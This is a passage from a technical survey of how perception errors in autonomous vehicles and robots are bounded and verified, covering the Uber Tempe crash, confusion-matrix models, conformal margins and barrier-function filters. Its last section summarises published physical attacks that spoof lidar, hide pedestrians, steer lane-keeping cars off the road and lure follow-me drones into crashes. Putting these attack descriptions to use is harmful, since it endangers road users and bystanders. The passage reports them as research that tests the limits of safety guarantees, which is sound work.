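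The wrong predictions delayed braking until the car no longer had room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 m from the point of collision and needed about 42 m to stop within the system's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake. When the software recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 m remained. The software then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced because it feared that false alarms would trigger extreme manoeuvres. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

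Classification only partly explains the crash. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system's design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. But that version also classified the woman correctly from 88 m away, so the simulation does not show how much the retained positions contributed.

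### Replacing the camera with a table of error rates

If an error has no size, an engineer can still count how often it happens. A confusion matrix is a table of such counts, with one row for each true class and one column for each reported class. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) uses these matrices to calculate the probability that a whole vehicle meets its requirement.

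Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied the idea to TaxiNet, a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway. They divided the positions into five classes and the headings into three, and counted TaxiNet's errors on 11,108 images. For heading, the matrix gives these probabilities:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
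|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These probabilities replace the camera and the network. Together with a simple controller and motion model, they form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. A program called PRISM then computes the probability that the aircraft ever moves more than 8 m from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

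An aircraft on the centreline and pointing straight ahead has a 27% chance of wrongly steering right, mostly because TaxiNet misclassifies its heading as left. The aircraft is then right of the centreline and pointing right, and there is a 3.7% chance that the controller steers right again, which takes the heading past 35 degrees. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about a 1% chance of violating the heading requirement by the second decision.

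Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time check that rejects an image if the network's internal values match a pattern associated with large errors. The aircraft then takes another picture and aborts after ten rejections in a row. About 82% of the images passed the check, and on these the network classified 76% of headings correctly, up from 70%. With the check, the same two-step calculation gives a 0.4% chance of a violation.

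The matrix comes from a limited sample, so Păsăreanu and colleagues used a second program, FACT, to compute confidence intervals for the probability of a violation. FACT could handle only four time steps within two hours, whereas PRISM analysed 30 steps in under a tenth of a second. To make even four steps feasible, they left out errors that never occurred in the data. For example, TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, but this shows only that the true rate is below about 0.14%, with 95% confidence. They could compare the intervals with and without these errors in only one case, and the difference was very small.

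The analysis assumes that the test images are independent samples from a fixed distribution, and that the camera's images in operation come from the same one. The Markov chain also assumes that, once the current state is known, earlier errors have no influence on the next one. Under this assumption, the chance of ten rejections in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But if a low sun causes the first rejection, the next nine images will probably be rejected too.

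### One miss in a hundred frames

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames, and the vehicle can cope with two missed frames in a row but not three. If the frames are independent, the probability of missing three given frames is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = one in a million

If misses persist, the probability of missing a pedestrian in three consecutive frames can be as high as 1%, for example when the detector never recognises one pedestrian in a hundred, perhaps because of an unusual coat, and always recognises the others. A detector whose misses are independent can have the same miss rate per frame and the same confusion matrix, but its probability of three misses in a row is 0.0001%, so the detector with persistent misses can be up to 10,000 times more dangerous. If each miss is followed by another with a probability of 90%, the probability of three in a row is 0.81%, close to the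 1% maximum.

The gap widens when a system tolerates longer runs of misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped car. Its software keeps tracking the stopped car through missed detections but loses it after nine in a row, and another five lead to a crash. With a miss rate of 1%, the probability of missing the stopped car in 14 given frames is 10⁻²⁸ if misses are independent and up to 1% if they are not.

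Whether misses are independent from one frame to the next depends on what causes them. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for perception, treats errors caused by rain or snow as independent between frames, but not errors caused by the reflectance of an oncoming car, because the surface stays the same. In the simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the length of detection gaps affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did.

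*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) partly accounts for correlated errors by using a separate confusion matrix for each environmental condition. Suppose the average miss rate of 1% comes from 0.1% by day and 9.1% at night, with a tenth of all driving at night. The probability of three misses in a row is then about 75 in a million, rather than the one in a million calculated from the average. Separate matrices capture this difference, but they still assume that repeated misses of the same dark coat on the same night are independent.

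### From a stopping requirement to a detection rate

The calculation can also run backwards, from a requirement on the vehicle to a requirement on the detector. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a thesis chapter based on work by Badithela and co-authors, does this for a car that must stop before a crosswalk if a pedestrian is there. Let d be the distance to the crosswalk, from 1 to 10 units, and P the probability that the car behaves correctly. The example requires

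P ≥ 0.99 × (1 − 0.1d)

By running the Markov chain for many confusion matrices, the researchers found a lower limit on P for the chosen controller:

P ≥ 1.58 × (detection rate) − 0.622

The car therefore meets the requirement if

detection rate ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d

and the rate is also at least 60%, the lowest value for which the limit on P applies. At a distance of 1 unit, the detector must recognise 95.7% of pedestrians. Like a perception contract, this number gives the detector's developers a target. However, the lower limit on P comes from sampled matrices, so an unsampled one could violate it. The requirement is also very lenient. At 1 unit it allows the car to fail in 11% of cases, and at 10 units it requires nothing.

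A real detector, the lidar network PointPillars, did much worse than 95.7% on the public nuScenes driving data. In single scans, it missed 34% of the pedestrians within 40 m. Counting every missed person can be too strict, since a car that detects one member of a group will stop for all of them. But checking only whether the car detected any pedestrian at a given distance is too lenient, because the detected person might be behind the car. The researchers therefore also divided the surroundings into patches about as wide as a car and checked each patch separately.

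Phantoms matter in this example too, because the car must not stop when there is no pedestrian. Making the detector more sensitive reduces misses but causes more unnecessary stops, so the detector with the highest detection rate does not always give the best overall result.

The analysis assumes stationary surroundings, exact object positions and independent detection of each object. It also leaves out tracking, which could retain a detected pedestrian when the detector misses them for a few frames. The resulting probabilities of correct behaviour were far below the 99.9999% or more that safety-critical systems often require.

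### Inflating detected obstacles

The method in *Perceive With Confidence* measures the error from a missed object in metres. A pre-trained network draws boxes around the obstacles it detects, and the software enlarges every box by the same margin. To choose the margin, the researchers simulated 400 rooms with one to five chairs each. A room's score is the smallest margin that makes the boxes cover every visible chair from each of 2,000 sampled robot configurations. If the network misses a chair from one configuration, the box around another object must grow until it covers that chair too, and if there is no other box, no margin is large enough.

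Conformal prediction turns the 400 scores into one margin. With 99% confidence over the draw of the calibration data, this margin is large enough in at least 85% of new rooms from the same distribution. In those rooms, a planner that stays within the area it knows to be free avoids all collisions. Each room counts as a single sample, so errors within a room may be correlated, as they may within a calibration run.

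The robot could hardly move if it kept all the enlarged boxes, so it treats a spot as occupied only if every view so far has marked it occupied. One bad view can then permanently erase a real chair from the map, so the margin has to be large enough for the worst view.

The researchers tested a four-legged robot in 30 real arrangements of four to eight chairs that it had not seen before. With a margin of 73 cm, the robot was safe in 90% of the trials. Calibrating on average errors instead of the worst view gave a margin of only 2 cm. With that margin, the system misclassified occupied space as free in every trial, and the robot hit a chair in half of them.

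The larger margin clearly did better, but 30 trials cannot confirm the 85% guarantee. A robot with a true safety rate of 76% would do at least this well in about one in 20 such series. The real rooms also contained more chairs than most of the calibration rooms, so they did not come from the same distribution.

*Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (Dong, Wu and Fang, 2026) combines a similar margin with control barrier functions. The method fits an ellipsoid around the measured points of each obstacle and enlarges it to cover the true points with a chosen probability. This accounts for noise in the measured points but not for obstacles that the sensor misses, because they have no ellipsoid. Dong and colleagues tested the method only in simulation.

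### Failures that remain without a bound

None of these methods bounds how long a detector can miss a person walking into the road. *Perceive With Confidence* covers only stationary obstacles, and a confusion matrix gives only the frequency of misses. Engineers could calibrate on whole drives, scoring each by its longest run of misses instead of its largest error. But 59 drives would again support only a bound that holds on 95% of future drives, which is far too weak for a car that makes thousands of trips.

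Changing class labels also still lack a bound. A confusion matrix describes labels in single frames, but the predictions in Tempe depended on the order in which the labels changed. An engineer could keep wrong labels from endangering pedestrians by ignoring the labels and assuming that any object may move in any direction at walking speed. But at 1.5 m/s a person covers 5.9 m in 3.9 seconds, which is more than the 4.1 m width of the lanes in Tempe. The car would have to slow down for almost everything in the next lane, including other cars.

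None of these models covers swapped tracks, because none records which detection belongs to which object over time. A margin around each car's current position does not help if the software predicts that car's path from another car's history.

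## What wide error bounds cost

When a perception error has a size, an engineer can assume a wider bound so that the actual error is more likely to stay within it. But the vehicle then performs worse on every drive, even when its camera is accurate.

Suppose the gap vehicle's camera is never off by more than e metres, so the controller aims to stop at 2 + e metres. If the camera always overestimates by e, the vehicle settles at 2 metres, and if it always underestimates by e, the vehicle settles at 2 + 2e metres. The table also shows how much earlier the vehicle slows down when it starts 10 metres away.

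| Bound e | Target | Vehicle settles between | Time to reach 4 m with an accurate camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 2 m | 2 and 2 m | 2.8 s |
| 0.5 m | 2.5 m | 2 and 3 m | 3.2 s |
| 1 m | 3 m | 2 and 4 m | 3.9 s |
| 2 m | 4 m | 2 and 6 m | never |

If the vehicle must stop within 3 m of the obstacle, the engineer cannot guarantee success once e exceeds 0.5 m. A true gap of 2 m overestimated by e gives the same reading as a true gap of (2 + 2e) m underestimated by e, so no controller can tell them apart without other information.

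Wide bounds can also rule out routes. A robot 60 cm wide has 15 cm to spare on each side of a 90 cm doorway. If its estimated sideways position can be wrong by 20 cm, no controller that relies on this estimate alone is guaranteed to get the robot through.

These losses may be conservatism, meaning performance or guaranteed territory given up because the proof covers errors that rarely or never occur. If the camera's errors never exceed 0.2 m near the obstacle, most of the loss is conservatism. But the vehicle loses accuracy because the camera is poor if the camera really makes errors of half a metre in both directions.

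A symmetric error bound is one source of conservatism. *Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out that only overestimates of the safety quantity endanger the system, so its filter subtracts a margin only for those. If the gap camera overestimates by at most 0.1 m and underestimates by at most 0.5 m, the vehicle can aim for 2.1 m instead of 2.5 m. It then settles between 2 and 2.6 m, well within the task's 3 m limit.

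### Lipschitz constants that rule out safe inputs

Because an MR-CBF filter subtracts Lipschitz constants multiplied by the error bound, it may find no permitted input even though a safe one exists. Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026), in *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties*, give an example with one state variable:

dx/dt = x(x² − 1.05²) + (1 − x²)·u, with h(x) = 1 − x² and α(h) = h

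The estimate is 1, and the true state lies between 0.95 and 1.05. At the estimate the gain is zero, so the input has no effect on the condition, and the drift and α(h) add up to 0.205. The Lipschitz constants on the safe set are 3.59 for the drift and 2 for α(h), so the filter requires a margin of at least 0.05 × 5.59 = 0.28. No input provides that margin, even though u = 2 satisfies the original barrier condition at every possible true state.

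Replacing the Lipschitz constants with exact ranges does not solve the problem. Over the possible states, the gain ranges from about −0.19 to 0.22, and the drift plus α(h) from −0.10 to 0.46. If any gain could occur with any drift, the lowest drift might come with either a positive or a negative gain, and no input would be safe for both. But the lowest drift occurs only at 1.05, where the gain is positive. Interval analysis of reachable sets raises false alarms for the same reason.

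Tan and colleagues therefore compute the set of gain and drift pairs that can occur together and enclose it in a polygon or ellipsoid. They prove that filling in the set to make it convex does not change which inputs are permitted. They then use duality, a standard optimisation technique, to turn the infinitely many conditions into a problem that a solver can handle at every control step.

The researchers tested the method on a system with a position, a speed and an input that sets the acceleration. The MR-CBF condition had no solution when the error could exceed 0.1 in each coordinate, while the new filter kept the system safe at every error level tested. However, the enclosure must contain every possible pair. For a simulated Segway, they fitted an ellipsoid to 1,000 sampled states, which does not prove that the ellipsoid contains the states in between. They also leave open whether the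 filter will always find a permitted input later in the run.

### One worst case for all states

A single bound has to cover the camera's worst error, even if that error is harmless where it occurs. Suppose the gap camera is off by up to 1 m at gaps above 4 m but by at most 0.3 m at smaller ones. With a single bound of 1 m, the vehicle must aim for 3 m and may settle as far away as 4 m. With separate bounds, it can aim for 2.3 m and settle between 2 and 2.6 m, because the large errors occur only when it is farther away.

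Geng and colleagues choose such regions automatically, using a method they call state-dependent conformal prediction. They divide the state space with cuts parallel to its axes. They then calibrate a separate bound for each region, much as Suganda and Hu do for their risk groups. The failure probabilities of all regions add to 5%, so by the union bound, the probability that every error in a run stays within its region's bound is at least 95%.

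A genetic algorithm searches for the best division into regions. It starts with 1,000 random divisions, keeps the better half, and creates new ones by combining and randomly changing those it kept. After 100 rounds it returns the best division. The algorithm gives more weight to small bounds in regions the vehicle visits often and early in the run, because early uncertainty has more time to grow. It can also allow a higher failure probability in regions with large errors. The researchers use separate runs to choose the regions and to calibrate the bounds, so the choice of regions does not bias the calibration.

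The bounds depend on the true state, which a vehicle does not know while driving. A finished controller can still be checked, because the reachability calculation works with sets of true states.

In two simulated tests, Geng and colleagues compared their method with bounds that vary by time step. In Mountain Car, a standard task, an underpowered car must roll back and forth to climb a hill, and a neural network estimates its position from blurred images. In the other test, a one-tenth-scale racing car took a corner using lidar. The table gives the total size of the reachable sets and the share of new runs in which all errors stayed within the bounds.

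| Task | Bounds | Size of reachable sets | Runs covered | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | By time step | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 h |
| Mountain Car | 2 regions | 9.50 | 95.2% | 96 h |
| Mountain Car | 4 regions | 5.25 | 95.2% | 111 h |
| Mountain Car | 7 regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 h |
| Racing car | By time step | 2.47 m² | 94.6% | 196 h |
| Racing car | 9 regions | 2.46 m² | 97.5% | 213 h |

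With seven regions, the Mountain Car sets were 21% smaller but took five times as long to compute. Using two regions gave much worse results than the time-based bounds, probably because the worst error in a large region sets the bound for all of it. For the racing car, the sets hardly shrank, and the proven distance from the wall rose from 19.8 to 21.0 cm.

Coverage in the racing task is 97.5%, above the 95% target. Geng and colleagues attribute the excess to the union bound over regions, which adds up the failure probabilities as if no two regions ever failed in the same run. Some of the remaining conservatism therefore comes from combining the regions.

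The racing car also shows how enclosing the reachable sets adds conservatism. Its controller always steers fully left or fully right, depending on the sign of the estimated error. When both signs are possible, the analysis must follow two branches, which can split again at later steps. To limit the number of branches, Geng and colleagues group those whose sets have nearby midpoints and enclose each group in one larger set, which keeps the result valid but makes it less precise.

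| Maximum number of branches | Size of reachable sets | Proven distance from wall | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.89 m² | 9.0 cm | 49 h |
| 50 | 3.06 m² | 19.9 cm | 74 h |
| 100 | 2.61 m² | 21.0 cm | 109 h |
| 300 | 2.46 m² | 21.0 cm | 213 h |
| 500 | 2.45 m² | 21.0 cm | 336 h |

Going from 25 to 100 branches increased the proven distance from the wall by 12 cm, ten times the gain from the regional bounds. Going beyond 100 added nothing, because the car passes closest to the wall just after the corner, before the branches multiply. An engineer who only needs to prove that the car misses the wall could stop at 100 and cut computing time by at least half.

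A controller's margin can vary with the state too. Nanayakkara and colleagues show that their margin, set by γ₁ and γ₂, can shrink as the system moves further inside the safe set without changing the form of the guarantee. The controller then interferes less where there is no danger.

### Errors that always push the wrong way

A worst-case proof allows the perception error to take its most harmful value at every step. Suppose the gap camera takes ten readings a second, with independent errors spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 m. These errors mostly cancel, and the settled gap varies with a standard deviation of less than 5 cm. A margin of 14 cm, or three standard deviations, would nearly always be enough, but the worst-case proof requires 50 cm. The larger margin is justified if the camera has a constant bias, so the engineer needs evidence about how successive errors are related before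 reducing it.

Paudel and Borquez use such a statistical model in estimation-aware reachability. Their method applies to robots whose estimator, such as a Kalman filter, reports how uncertain its estimate is. The reachability calculation covers the estimate and its uncertainty as well as the motion of the robot. It enlarges the unsafe set by

κ × largest standard deviation of the position estimate

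where the engineer chooses κ. New measurements also shift the estimate. The method treats each surprise, the difference between a measurement and its predicted value, as an adversary's choice within κ standard deviations. The calculation therefore anticipates how the estimate and its uncertainty may change, which a fixed margin around the unsafe set cannot do.

At any one moment, a robot that the method certifies as safe is outside the true unsafe set with a probability of at least

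1 − exp(−κ²/2)

for an uncertain position in two dimensions. This is 86.5% for κ = 2 and 98.9% for κ = 3. The guarantee does not cover a whole run. It also requires errors that follow a bell curve centred on zero, with the spread that the estimator reports. Learned perception often has biased errors, so this is a much stronger assumption than an error bound.

In one of their simulations, a quadrotor flew past an obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m in the worst possible wind. Each row of the table covers 2,000 runs. Clearance is the quadrotor's closest distance to the obstacle's edge, and a negative value means the quadrotor was inside the obstacle.

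| Filter | Collisions | Mean clearance | Distance from obstacle's centre when filter first acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 70.8% | −0.078 m | 0.78 m |
| Fixed margin, typical uncertainty, κ = 3 | 0.2% | 0.428 m | 1.29 m |
| Fixed margin, maximum uncertainty, κ = 2 | 0% | 0.519 m | 1.38 m |
| Fixed margin, maximum uncertainty, κ = 3 | 0% | 0.791 m | 1.63 m |
| Estimation-aware, κ = 2 | 1.55% | 0.316 m | 1.22 m |
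| Estimation-aware, κ = 3 | 0% | 0.490 m | 1.41 m |

With κ = 3, the maximum fixed margin and the estimation-aware filter both prevented all collisions, but the estimation-aware filter let the quadrotor fly 30 cm closer on average. Most of this advantage disappears when the fixed margin uses κ = 2, which also prevented all collisions and gave only 3 cm more clearance than the estimation-aware filter. The test also could not show the benefit of adapting to changing uncertainty, because uncertainty stayed at the estimator's steady-state value throughout every run.

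A second simulation did test this, using a car that drove past an obstacle while moving away from a beacon, which made its position measurements less accurate. With the filter that had no margin, the car collided in 61.3% of 2,000 runs. The maximum fixed margin and the estimation-aware filter again prevented all collisions, with mean clearances of 1.14 m and 0.70 m respectively. The fixed margin changed the car's steering in 49% of time steps, compared with 29% for the estimation-aware filter. A barrier-based filter that used the same estimates found no permitted command in 13% of steps, mostly when the car was heading straight for the obstacle's centre.

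In the third simulation, a vehicle had to escape a pursuer that always made the most dangerous turn, and the researchers deliberately made the sensor very noisy. The method's unsafe region was on average 13.6 times as large as with perfect perception when the initial uncertainty was low, and 37 times as large when it was high. The ranges below cover three levels of initial uncertainty, with 7,500 runs each.

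| Filter | Collisions | Runs in which the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4–31.4% | 0% |
| No margin | 24.3–30.4% | 20–23% |
| Maximum fixed margin | 4.1–7.2% | 53–86% |
| Estimation-aware | 0.1–2.5% | 91–100% |

Without a filter, about 70% of the runs ended safely, so in roughly two-thirds of all runs the estimation-aware filter intervened when the vehicle would have been safe without it. The intervention rate is partly due to the test design, since every run started just 0.3 m outside that filter's unsafe region.

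The remaining collisions do not contradict the guarantee, which applies only to single moments. They may also be due to errors in the neural network that approximates the value function. The network classified as safe 4 to 9% of the region that was unsafe according to a more accurate grid calculation.

### When the possible states call for opposite inputs

A robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. If it doesn't know which side of the obstacle's centre it is on, each direction may be wrong for some of its possible positions. A filter that requires one input to be safe for all of these positions may allow the robot only to slow down. Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, observed this with Tan and colleagues' method, which sometimes failed to get a robot past an obstacle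 within the time limit. Filters that check the safety condition only at the estimated state and add a margin kept the robot moving, but they allowed more collisions as the estimation errors grew.

Rober and colleagues combine the two approaches. They take the worst drift over all possible states s but evaluate the gain only at the estimate:

smallest value of [ F(s) + α(h(s)) ] + G(x̂)·u ≥ 0

The filter can then choose one side. The input it chooses may still be unsafe because the gain at the true state may differ, so the filter then calculates how much the term G·u could fall over the possible states. If the left-hand side of the condition is at least as large as this fall, the input is safe for all of those states. Otherwise, safety is not guaranteed at that step.

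The new condition does not replace Tan and colleagues' method in every case. In their one-variable example, the gain at the estimate is zero and the worst drift term is −0.10, so the new condition has no solution either, although u = 2 is safe.

The second version replaces the search for the worst drift with a neural network that takes the estimate and the error bound and returns a margin. The researchers first train the network to reproduce the worst-case margin, then fine-tune it on simulated runs, penalising collisions, changes to the original controller's commands and large margins. The network learns to reduce the margin where the simulated robot has room to spare, but the resulting filter has no formal guarantee.

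The table shows results for a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables and position errors of up to 0.3 m, over 1,000 runs per filter.

| Filter | Collisions | Runs out of time | Average time to goal | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier | 17.7% | 0% | 4.50 s | 0.47 ms |
| Tan and colleagues | 0% | 2.0% | 4.68 s | 45.28 ms |
| Worst-case drift | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s | 2.27 ms |
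| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s | 0.57 ms |

The learned margin saved only 0.12 seconds of flight time compared with Tan and colleagues' filter. Its larger advantages were that every run reached the goal and each step took about an eightieth of the computing time.

The researchers also tested the learned margin on a real four-legged robot, which underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%. They added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot avoided both obstacles in all 10 trials with the learned margin and in 7 of 10 with an ordinary barrier filter. If both filters were equally safe, a difference this large in favour of the learned margin would still occur about one time in ten. The researchers gave the network an error bound set to cover both errors, so the trials did not test what happens when the bound is wrong.

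### Finding the main source of conservatism

An engineer whose proof fails, or whose vehicle is too cautious, can test the possible sources one at a time:

1. Simulate the controller with recorded camera errors, taking each error from a recorded state close to the simulated one. If the vehicle still fails its task, better mathematics will not help.
2. Search for the worst simulated run under the assumed bound and compare it with the edge of the reachable set. A large difference suggests that the sets are too loose, or that the search missed the worst run.
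3. At states where the filter finds no input, check the original barrier condition on a dense grid of possible true states. If some input satisfies it everywhere on the grid, the Lipschitz constants are probably to blame. If different states require opposite inputs, the problem is the demand for one input that suits them all.
4. Repeat the analysis using the largest recorded error in each region as that region's bound. A big improvement means that a single worst case was responsible.
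5. Compare the coverage on new runs with the target. Coverage well above it points to a union bound.
6. Compare the worst run from step 2 with the simulations from step 1. If the regional bounds do not explain the difference, it probably comes from errors that push the wrong way at every step.

These tests only locate the problem. For example, the largest error recorded in a region is not yet a valid bound. The remedies also differ in what the engineer must assume or provide.

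| Source | Remedy | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Loose reachable sets | More branches or better set shapes | Computing time |
| Lipschitz constants | Enclose the gains and drifts that occur together | A proof that the enclosure is complete |
| One bound for all states | Regional bounds | Enough data from each region |
| Union bound over time | One score for each run | Exchangeable runs |
| Worst error at every step | Statistical model of the errors | A correct error distribution |
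| One input for all possible states | Gain at the estimate, or a learned margin | A check at every step, or no guarantee |

Engineers can reasonably start by tightening the loose sets, because this requires no new assumption about the camera. A statistical model can help more, but it replaces a limit on the size of errors with a claim about their whole distribution, which is harder to test. If the vehicle fails its task even with the recorded errors, the engineer needs a better camera, another sensor or a narrower operating domain.

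## Attacks that push perception outside the assumed bound

An ordinary camera rarely makes the most harmful error at every step, but an attacker can make it do so. A worst-case proof still holds if these errors stay within the assumed bound, but it doesn't cover larger ones. The evidence for the bound doesn't rule out larger errors under attack, because it comes from images that nobody chose to cause errors.

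Suppose tests support a perception error bound of 0.5 m for the gap vehicle, which reads its camera once a second and aims to stop 2.5 m from the obstacle. When the gap is 2.5 m, an attack makes the camera overestimate it by 2 m. The vehicle drives at 0.5 × (4.5 − 2.5) = 1 m/s, and one second later it is 1.5 m from the obstacle. If the attack continues, the gap falls to 1 m after another second and then approaches 0.5 m. A single 2 m overestimate at a gap of 10 m would do no harm, since the vehicle would still be 5.25 m away a second later. An attacker can wait until the vehicle is close to the obstacle, whereas a natural error may occur at either distance.

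More ordinary data would not help. If one image in a billion causes a 2 m error, a test with a million random images will almost certainly include no such image, but an attacker can search for one and arrange for the camera to see it. A conformal bound gives no guarantee for the attacked image, because that image is not exchangeable with the calibration images. A slope limit measured without the attack does not help either, because it describes only how the error changes as the vehicle moves along an unaltered road.

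Any guarantee against attacks needs an attacker model, which is a description of what the attacker knows and can change. A white-box attacker knows the perception software completely, while a black-box attacker has no access to its inner workings.

### Shifting the estimate

Automated lane centring steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, tested whether a road patch that looks like a dirty repair could make such a car leave its lane. They targeted the lane-centring software in OpenPilot, a production driver-assistance system, and assumed a white-box attacker who also has a model of the car's motion.

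In 80 scenarios based on recordings of real drives, the attack succeeded more than 97.5% of the time. Success meant moving the car 0.735 m sideways on a highway, or 0.285 m on a local road, within the 2.5 seconds an average driver needs to react. The attack took 0.9 seconds on average.

An error on a single image could not do this. The car limits how fast its steering angle can change, so at 45 mph one error moves it sideways by at most 0.3 mm before the next image arrives. The reported steering limits imply 20 images a second, so the attack needs about 18 images to succeed. The patch can cause errors on all of them because it stays in view. Each error also turns the car further in the wrong direction, so the sideways movement speeds up.

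In a simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run. The researchers also injected traces of the attack into a real car, which then hit dummy obstacles in all 10 trials, even with automatic emergency braking on. The real-car trials show what the errors would do to a car, but they don't test whether a printed patch would cause those errors on a real road.

Lidar-based position estimates are vulnerable too. In *SLAMSpoof* (2025), false laser signals misled a real robot about its own position during a long drive.

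### Adding and removing objects

A lidar times the return of its own laser pulses, so stronger pulses from another source can overwrite its measurements. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues used a roadside device to hide a pedestrian from the lidar of an approaching car (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, 2025).

The basic version of the attack doesn't require knowing the lidar's scan pattern, but the device needs a straight, flat road and a known lidar height. With the car at 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 m away, which is the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time.

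Some newer lidars mark their pulses so that they can recognise their own. The researchers attacked one of these lidars with an adapted method that requires partial knowledge of its timing. At 60 km/h, the detector missed the pedestrian 87% of the time at distances of 30 to 40 m and 50% of the time at 20 to 30 m. At the shorter range, it missed the pedestrian 51% of the time without any attack, so the result doesn't show that the attack worked there.

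Driving software did not control the car in these fast tests. The closed-loop tests used a small vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. In one test, at up to 5 km/h, the vehicle stopped 7 m before an inflatable mock car when there was no attack, but drove into it under attack. In another, at up to 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a wall that did not exist and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. This version of the attack required exact knowledge of the lidar's scan pattern and fails against lidars that randomise their timing.

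Attackers can also create false objects with projected light. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes how other researchers misled a Tesla Model S at night by projecting lane lines from a drone. An error bound in metres does not cover a hidden pedestrian or a phantom wall, just as it does not cover natural missed detections.

### Errors coordinated over time

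A delay can push an otherwise accurate estimate outside its bound. If the gap vehicle is moving at 2 m/s and an attack delays its images by half a second, the estimated gap is 1 m too large. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, describes how false laser signals can delay lidar detection. If the vehicle relies mainly on its lidar, the delay can lead to planning errors and a collision, depending on the traffic.

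An attack can also adapt its errors to the vehicle's response. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) studies drones that follow a person, and its attack closely resembles the gap example. The tracking software draws a box around the person in each image, and the drone keeps its distance by keeping the box the same size. A pattern printed on an umbrella makes the software draw the box around only a small part of the umbrella. The drone reacts as if the person had moved away and flies closer. If the box shrinks to half its proper size, the drone halves its distance.

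One version of the pattern shrinks the box by a roughly constant factor, so the drone stops approaching once the box is back to its original size. A second version shrinks it more as the drone gets closer. The researchers tested both versions with white-box access to two tracking networks, starting from seven distances between 6 and 12 m. The first version never brought the drone within 0.5 m of the umbrella, while the second did every time. For safety, a person carried the drone forward until the box had regained its original size, so these tests left out the dynamics of real flight.

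The researchers then flew three commercial drones ten times each, without access to the drones' software. One of the umbrella patterns worked on all three drones, and the others worked on none. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 m away and came within 9 m in six flights and within 6 m in three, but never within 0.5 m. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir normally follow at about 2 m. The Neo crashed in six flights and the HoverAir in eight.

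An attacker can also make the false boxes move plausibly. This reduced the detection rate of one run-time alarm from 60.7% to 2.8%.

*Beyond Crash* (2026) describes a longer attack, in which a vehicle drives ahead of the victim and displays patterns that lead the victim to a destination the attacker chose. Both vehicles keep obeying traffic lights and stop signs, so the victim can end up at the wrong destination without a collision. The attack worked in the CARLA simulator and on a small physical car.

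### Why some attacks fail on whole vehicles

Patch attacks on stop signs can be much weaker outside the laboratory. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed signs from earlier attack studies and filmed them from the road. The best attack hid the sign from a detector tested on its own in 71% of cases. They then put the measured detection rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and control. At 25, 30 and 35 mph, none of the attacks made the car run a stop sign.

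The difference comes from the tracker. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 m to stop. With one of the patches, the detector still recognised the sign 90.4% of the time at 15 to 20 m. The tracker then retained the sign even if the detector missed it closer up, where it was too late to brake anyway. The original attacks failed partly because their designers had not accounted for the rest of the car. When the researchers redesigned the attacks to work at the distances that matter for braking, the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points.

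The simulation may also have overstated the car's safety, because it dropped detections randomly at the measured rates, whereas a patch that stays in view can cause persistent misses. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the gap between detector and system results as a reason to test attacks on real hardware in a closed loop.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, presented in 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested printed patches on four commercial car models from 2023 and 2024. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the patches using public neural networks. They tried 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, three times each. Two combinations worked every time, both against stop-sign recognition in the same car, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was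 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original attack papers.

Three failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%, so the result for any one combination is weak evidence. But 84 failures across 28 combinations make it unlikely that these attacks work on commercial cars in general. The tests took place at 5 mph in sunny weather, and an attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign to the driver. The tests did not measure whether a car would brake.

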